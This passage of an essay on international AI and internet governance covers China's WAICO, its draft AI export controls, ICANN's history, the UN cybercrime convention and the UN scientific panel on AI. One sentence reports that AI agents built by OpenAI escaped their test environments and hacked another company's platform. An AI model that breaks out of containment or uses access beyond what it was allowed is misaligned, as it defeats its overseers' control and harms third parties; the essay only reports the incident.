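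The UN has its own process, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. All UN members could join the first one, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where Guterres promoted a fund for AI skills, data and affordable computing. Graylin gives two readings of how WAICO's work overlaps with the UN's. WAICO could be a rival, meant to set standards and create dependence on China before the UN agrees on anything binding, or it could complement the UN, since its programme of training and access closely matches the proposed fund. He thinks the first reading is right about China's intent and the second about the substance, and he recommends that Western governments engage with WAICO, for instance as observers. A published work programme and voting rules would help to show which reading is right. If the members can outvote China on a standard that Chinese companies dislike, the case for calling WAICO a rival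 becomes much weaker.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi presented WAICO on 17 July 2026, the day after the signing, in his first keynote at the World AI Conference. Loke, another of the four specialists, groups Xi's message under four themes: openness and shared development, safety and control, cultural diversity, and global governance by consensus. These are close to those Xi set out for the internet in 2015.

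He also offered 5,000 AI training places over five years for people from developing countries, and cooperation centres with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The offer is useful but small. If the more than 130 developing countries in the Group of 77 shared the places equally, each would get seven or eight a year.

The part about safety has divided observers. Loke says Xi distinguished risks internal to AI systems from external ones, which roughly matches the Western distinction between systems that escape their makers' control and people who misuse them. Triolo calls the remarks groundbreaking. Graylin, at the same conference, heard that leading Chinese developers mostly treat safety as regulatory compliance and give little priority to loss of control, although some safety institutes take it seriously.

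Both could be right, because a president's speech can go further than what companies do. The system for the risk-based testing that China proposed in 2023 is also incomplete. Triolo calls the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the country's most capable tester of advanced models. But the laboratory also builds such models, and he finds little public evidence that it has the legal power to inspect a competitor's model before release.

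### Chip controls and China's own export list

Considerable evidence supports China's promise of openness. Chinese companies regularly release the trained parameters of strong models, so anyone can download, modify and run them. Xinhua reports more than 10 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese open-source models. One developer may download a model many times, but even a small fraction of that many users would be impressive. Commercial interest explains much of this openness. Heads of Chinese AI companies told Graylin that they faced no government pressure to keep their models closed, even as news agencies reported that officials were considering limits on exporting the best ones.

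Those limits appeared in draft on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they cover 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need to comply when it deploys a model abroad that contains restricted technology, but not when foreign customers only use the model through an application programming interface (API), which sends their requests to the provider's own computers.

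The draft would also exempt technology already public through open-source releases or published papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology could still be exported freely.

The draft would ban exports of 14 technologies. They include AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and models trained on Chinese "core data", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026). The government called the controls "necessary" and cited the danger of "misuse and abuse", according to Chan's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026). Chan's headline is premature, because the controls were only proposed. The public could comment until 15 November, with a final version to follow, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology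 Amid US Trade Truce* (2026). But a consultant quoted there said that the duty to register exports applied immediately, and that in most cases control did not mean prohibition.

China objects to American controls on AI hardware while drafting its own controls on AI technology. Parts of the draft are nonetheless consistent with the 2023 Initiative. Banning the export of tools for writing malware is one way to prevent the criminal misuse that China warned about, and few governments would oppose it. The draft's exemptions would also let foreign developers keep using Chinese models that are already public.

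The reason China gives is problematic. In the ten-year review, the institutes reject "security as a pretext" for technology blockades. This wording leaves room for genuine security concerns, and China presumably regards its own as genuine. The United States says its concerns about chips that could serve the Chinese military are genuine too. Neither the Initiative nor the review contains a test for distinguishing genuine concerns from pretexts, so each government judges its own case. Graylin had warned in July that China might adopt the kind of restrictions it condemns.

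The exemption for public technology also protects new technology less well than technology that is already public. If a Chinese company finished a new model next year using a listed technique that was not yet public, it would probably need a licence before it could release the model for download abroad, though it could sell access through an API straight away. The simplified procedure might make the licence easy to get.

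A hospital in a developing country that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever happens in Beijing, while one that uses an API depends on a company in China, under Chinese law, to keep the service on. This is much the same dependence that China complains about when it worries about losing the ".cn" domain.

The timing makes China's motive hard to determine. China published the draft while it and the United States were making progress on AI safety talks and on a system for notifying each other of dangerous AI incidents, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). It may have wanted leverage in those talks, or it may have decided that its best models had become too valuable to give away. How readily the commerce ministry licenses new open models under the final rules will be better evidence of the motive than the text of the draft.

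## The multistakeholder case and where the two sides disagree

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately owned networks, which can exchange traffic because their operators follow the same technical rules. Engineers write most of these rules in open groups, and operators adopt the ones that work. Supporters of multistakeholder governance want these engineers and operators to stay closely involved in decisions about the internet, both for their expertise and as a check on governments.

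In 2011, for example, members of the US Congress wanted to make internet providers stop looking up the addresses of pirate sites. The aim was legitimate, but the legislators had not understood what their rule would break. Engineers pointed out that providers would have to tamper with the answers their customers received, just as an attacker does, while the industry was introducing a security system to detect such tampering. In January 2012 the sponsor of the House bill agreed to drop the provision.

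The other worry is capture, because a government that controls a network alone can use it to spy, censor or punish a rival. If it has to share control with companies, engineers and users' groups, it needs the agreement of people who often have reasons to refuse. This works as long as their interests differ from the government's, even if they are not wise or public-spirited. The argument applies to every government, including the American one.

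Supporters sometimes overstate both points. Knowledge of how networks run does not settle whether a country should ban hate speech. Sharing control helps only those who can take part, and the UN's Working Group on Internet Governance (2005) found that the cost and location of meetings kept many people out, especially those from developing countries and small organisations.

### A definition both sides can use

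That working group had 40 members from governments, business and civil society, who took part as equals. It defined internet governance as all three groups, "in their respective roles", developing and applying the shared rules and procedures that shape the internet. Governments adopted the definition at a UN summit in Tunis later that year.

The phrase about roles is important. The Working Group on Internet Governance assigned public policymaking, oversight, legislation and treaty-making to governments. Companies would regulate themselves, develop technology and contribute to policy, while civil society would contribute expertise and the views of excluded groups. A Chinese diplomat could accept most of this list. The group could not agree on who should oversee the internet's core systems, so it proposed four options.

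Its list of urgent problems included restrictions on free expression, which is the main complaint against China, and "unilateral control by the United States Government" over the master list of top-level domains, which was China's complaint.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly held WSIS+20, a review of the summit's results after twenty years. Governments kept the definition and made the Internet Governance Forum permanent. The forum is a yearly UN meeting where all the groups discuss policy but make no binding decisions.

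Many Western governments had defended the multistakeholder approach more forcefully in 2022. Marañon's *Joint Declaration for the "Future of the Internet"* (2022) reported that the United States and more than 60 partners had launched a declaration against what they called "rising digital authoritarianism". The Council of the European Union's *Declaration for the Future of the Internet* (2022) contains the signatories' promises, which are not legally binding, to "protect and strengthen" multistakeholder governance and not to shut down the internet or block lawful content.

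Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a former ICANN board member, broadly supported the principles in *How to Save the "Past" in the "Future of the Internet"* (CircleID, 2022), but noted that only governments had signed the text and that companies, engineers and civil society had no broad part in drafting it. He asked how credible such a defence of the multistakeholder approach could be.

### ICANN's release from American oversight

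The signatories also said that a multistakeholder approach had governed the internet's names and numbers "from the beginning". That leaves out the American role. Until 2016, ICANN checked each request to change the master list of top-level domains, the US Commerce Department approved it, and the American company Verisign entered the change in the list. No other government had a say in the approval.

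In 2014 the United States offered to give up this role, on condition that no government-led or intergovernmental body took it over. Companies, engineers, governments and users' groups spent two years working out a replacement, and the American contract lapsed on 1 October 2016. Now an affiliate of ICANN checks each request and Verisign enters it, without government approval. Five groups within ICANN, one of them made up of governments, can together reject its budget or remove its board. When governments agree on advice, the board can reject it only with a 60% majority, so governments have considerable influence but no veto.

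A 2022 case tested the fear that someone could cut a country off from the internet. Days after Russia invaded, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke ".ru", and ICANN refused, saying it had to stay neutral. The United States was imposing heavy sanctions on Russia at the time, so the refusal is good evidence that ICANN does not simply follow American foreign policy.

In the other, less reassuring case, victims of terrorism who had won damages against Iran asked American courts to let them seize the country's domain, ".ir". An appeals court refused in August 2016 because a seizure would harm too many other people, but it left open whether a domain could count as property that creditors may seize. Iran kept its domain because American judges weighed the harm sensibly, and Iran had no say in choosing the judges or the law.

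The Chinese reply has some force, because a system open to everyone can still leave one country's institutions in the strongest position. ICANN is subject to American law, and nine of the twelve organisations that run root servers are American, including NASA and two parts of the US military. China still wants ICANN to give developing countries more representation, according to its State Council Information Office.

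Qi Xiaoxia, head of international cooperation at the CAC, went further in responding to the 2022 declaration. In Global Times' *White paper details China's wisdom in cyberspace governance* (2022), she accused its backers of imposing their own standards and drawing "small circles". Her criticism had some basis, since the United States had originally planned an alliance of like-minded countries. It later dropped the alliance for a text that any government could sign, although CircleID reported that nobody had published a procedure for joining.

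None of this shows that joint management by states would be safer. If governments had controlled the list in 2022, Ukraine's request would have become a diplomatic vote. Legal immunity for ICANN's technical work would better address the problem in the Iranian case, because it would limit American power without giving other governments control of the list.

### The West is not one camp

European governments did not fully share the American view even in 2022, and the two sides disagree much more over AI. CircleID credits the EU with adding a reference to each state's "regulatory autonomy" to the 2022 declaration, which made the text less centred on the United States.

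In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a UN debate that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", as Axios (2025) reported. A month later, the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) called attempts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive" and said that "AI governance must respect national sovereignty". Kratsios repeated the rejection at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

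CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* calls the 2025 US stance a sharp break from earlier positions, including those of Trump's first term. Earlier in 2025, the United States declined to sign a non-binding summit declaration in Paris but did not reject global governance outright.

The American position had not softened by September 2026. France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of advanced AI. Kratsios warned the meeting that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The centre also reports that the United States has a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, so Washington evidently accepts some agreements.

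China and the United States now both appeal to sovereignty but draw opposite conclusions about the UN. China wants the UN to be the main channel for setting global AI rules because every state has an equal place there. The United States wants to keep the UN out because a state that leads in AI has more to lose from common rules. On the UN's role, France is closer to China than to the United States, its ally.

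### Who has the last word

China's official vocabulary has moved closer to the Western one, at least in writing about AI:

| Text | Chinese | Literal meaning | Official English |
|---|---|---|---|
| White paper, 2022 | 多边参与、多方参与 | Participation by many states and by many parties | "multilateral participation and multiparty participation" |
| AI initiative, 2023 | 多利益攸关方积极参与 | Active participation by multiple stakeholders | "active involvement from multiple stakeholders" |

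In the Chinese text of the white paper, the term "multistakeholder" (多利益相关方) appears only in the name of a UN advisory group. Everywhere else the Information Office prefers "multiparty", which does not imply having a stake in the outcome. The English version is looser, and its proposal on a fairer governance system shortens the Chinese pair of terms to "multilateral participation" and then mentions "various parties".

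In the Chinese text of the AI initiative, by contrast, the government uses a standard term for multiple stakeholders. This changes who takes part, but the verb is still "participate" (参与), and participation is to be based on consensus and respect for differences between countries. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs translates the phrase about consensus as "consensus-based decision-making" without saying whose consensus counts. If it means consensus among governments, as it usually does at the UN, companies and experts may speak but cannot block a decision.

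The UN cybercrime convention shows more clearly how this works in practice. Russia started the process in 2019 against the votes of the United States and the EU countries. During the negotiations, companies and campaign groups could attend open sessions, make statements and submit papers, but only governments could decide.

Technology companies and human rights groups, which seldom agree, both warned against the convention. It lets governments ask each other for electronic evidence of any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. In some countries, such crimes include criticising the government. The negotiators kept this rule but also kept safeguards. A state may refuse to help if it has good reason to think a request aims to punish someone for their political opinions, and nobody may interpret the convention as permitting the suppression of human rights.

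The General Assembly then adopted the text without a vote. The European Union and Britain signed it alongside China in October 2025, but the United States did not. The World Internet Conference credits China with a leading role, and the outcome does fit the Chinese model well, since other groups were heard but states made the final decision. But European governments also accepted that model when they wanted a treaty, so it is hard to present final decision-making by states as a uniquely Chinese demand.

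The UN's scientific panel on AI divides the work differently. Its 40 members decide what the evidence shows but may not prescribe policy. The General Assembly created the panel in 2025 and appoints its members, who serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. Their first report, in July 2026, covered seven areas, from the progress of AI to human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, warned that scientists could not rule out "catastrophic harm" as AI becomes more capable.

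This arrangement answers the multistakeholder argument about knowledge without giving experts a vote on the rules. The Center on International Cooperation reported that in September 2026 the panel described how AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments and hacked another company's platform. A panel that depended on companies' goodwill might have found it harder to publish such an account.

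Governments could still put pressure on the UN's AI panel through appointments. Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies need both political legitimacy and freedom from political influence. He says they lose authority when they fail to balance the two.

### What sovereignty covers

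Chinese writers often cite two reports by UN expert groups on information security, which support part of their case. In 2013 experts from 15 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed that international law applies to what states do online and that sovereignty covers states' "jurisdiction over ICT [information and communications technology] infrastructure within their territory". A larger group repeated this in 2015 and added eleven voluntary norms, including one that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber activity.

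The experts did not say that sovereignty lets a state decide what its people may read. "Infrastructure" means cables, servers and similar equipment, and a state's power over a server does not determine what content it may hold. Both groups also tied security to human rights. According to the 2015 norms, states should follow UN resolutions under which people have the same rights online as offline.

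The experts also did not settle when a cyber operation against another country violates its sovereignty. Western governments disagree on this among themselves. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that he saw no separate rule of sovereignty for cyber operations, while France holds that there is one.

The main dispute over content is whether outsiders may judge a country's restrictions. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, a restriction on speech must have a basis in law and be necessary for a recognised purpose, such as public order. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. Under the Chinese reading of sovereignty, a domestic law is enough to justify blocking a foreign newspaper, whereas under the covenant the government would also have to show that the block was necessary.

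Europe has a court that can apply this kind of test. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey after an order aimed at one web page had blocked a whole Google service, including a student's unrelated site. Turkey kept its sovereignty and its own internet laws, but the student could challenge the block in a court outside the country. The 2022 declaration provides no comparable way to complain. Its signatories promise not to interfere with "lawful content", but each of them decides in the first instance what is lawful.

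### How far other states agree

The World Internet Conference's ten-year review calls the shared-future concept "an international consensus", but the institutes behind it list their texts as proof of a consensus about cyber sovereignty, which is a different claim. Most of the evidence supports only the general principle.

The list includes the UN expert reports, a 2016 BRICS declaration, a digital economy initiative with Southeast Asian countries, two Shanghai Cooperation Organisation declarations, and a China–Africa initiative. A government can agree with nearly all of these without having a view on Xi's concept.

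Only the China–Africa initiative has the concept in its title. According to China's State Council Information Office, "the Chinese side put forward" the text at an online forum in August 2021, where attendees included representatives of the African Union and 14 African countries. The office says the African representatives responded positively, but 14 countries are only about a quarter of Africa's total, and their attendance does not mean they signed the text.

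Some endorsements are clearer. Vietnam's deputy prime minister said in 2024 that he "highly identifies with" the concept, according to Chinese state media quoted by the China Media Project. He was speaking as China's guest at the Wuzhen conference, so the remark may have been mostly courtesy.

The institutes also count the EU's talk of "technological sovereignty" and a Russian law on controlling the national internet as agreement. The European idea is mainly about depending less on foreign technology. If any use of the word "sovereignty" counts as agreement, the American statement of October 2025 would count too, and the consensus would be almost meaningless because nearly everyone would be part of it.

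The multistakeholder side should face the same test. When the 2022 declaration appeared, about 60 of the UN's 193 members supported it, and India, Brazil and South Africa had not signed. Supporters of the multistakeholder model can cite the 2005 definition, which all UN members accepted, but that definition does not settle how power is divided. Most governments seem willing to support sovereignty, participation and the UN in general terms, and seem to see little reason to choose a side.

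### Whether the contrast fits AI

Governments also wrote the main Western rules for AI. In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, issued a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Its members negotiated the text with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States. Campaign groups and companies took part as observers, but in early 2023 the United States asked for the drafting to move to a group that excluded them, and the negotiators agreed.

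This is procedurally very close to what China calls multiparty participation, but the substance is different. The convention requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout an AI system's life, whereas China's initiative mentions rights but leaves each state to its own policies. However, the convention exempts national security and gives governments much freedom in how they deal with private companies.

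AI also changes the argument about capture. Sharing control of the internet's single master list of top-level domains keeps any one party from abusing it, but advanced AI models belong to a few competing companies. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University describes technology firms and standards bodies as "quasi-governance actors" in *Global AI Governance* (2025). Giving these firms a vote on international rules would add to the power they already have.

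AI companies still need to take part, because they know things about their systems that nobody else does. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) reported that the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026 brought together governments, technology companies, academics and civil society. For AI, the strongest multistakeholder argument is for including independent scientists, civil society and outside testers, who can check what both companies and governments claim.
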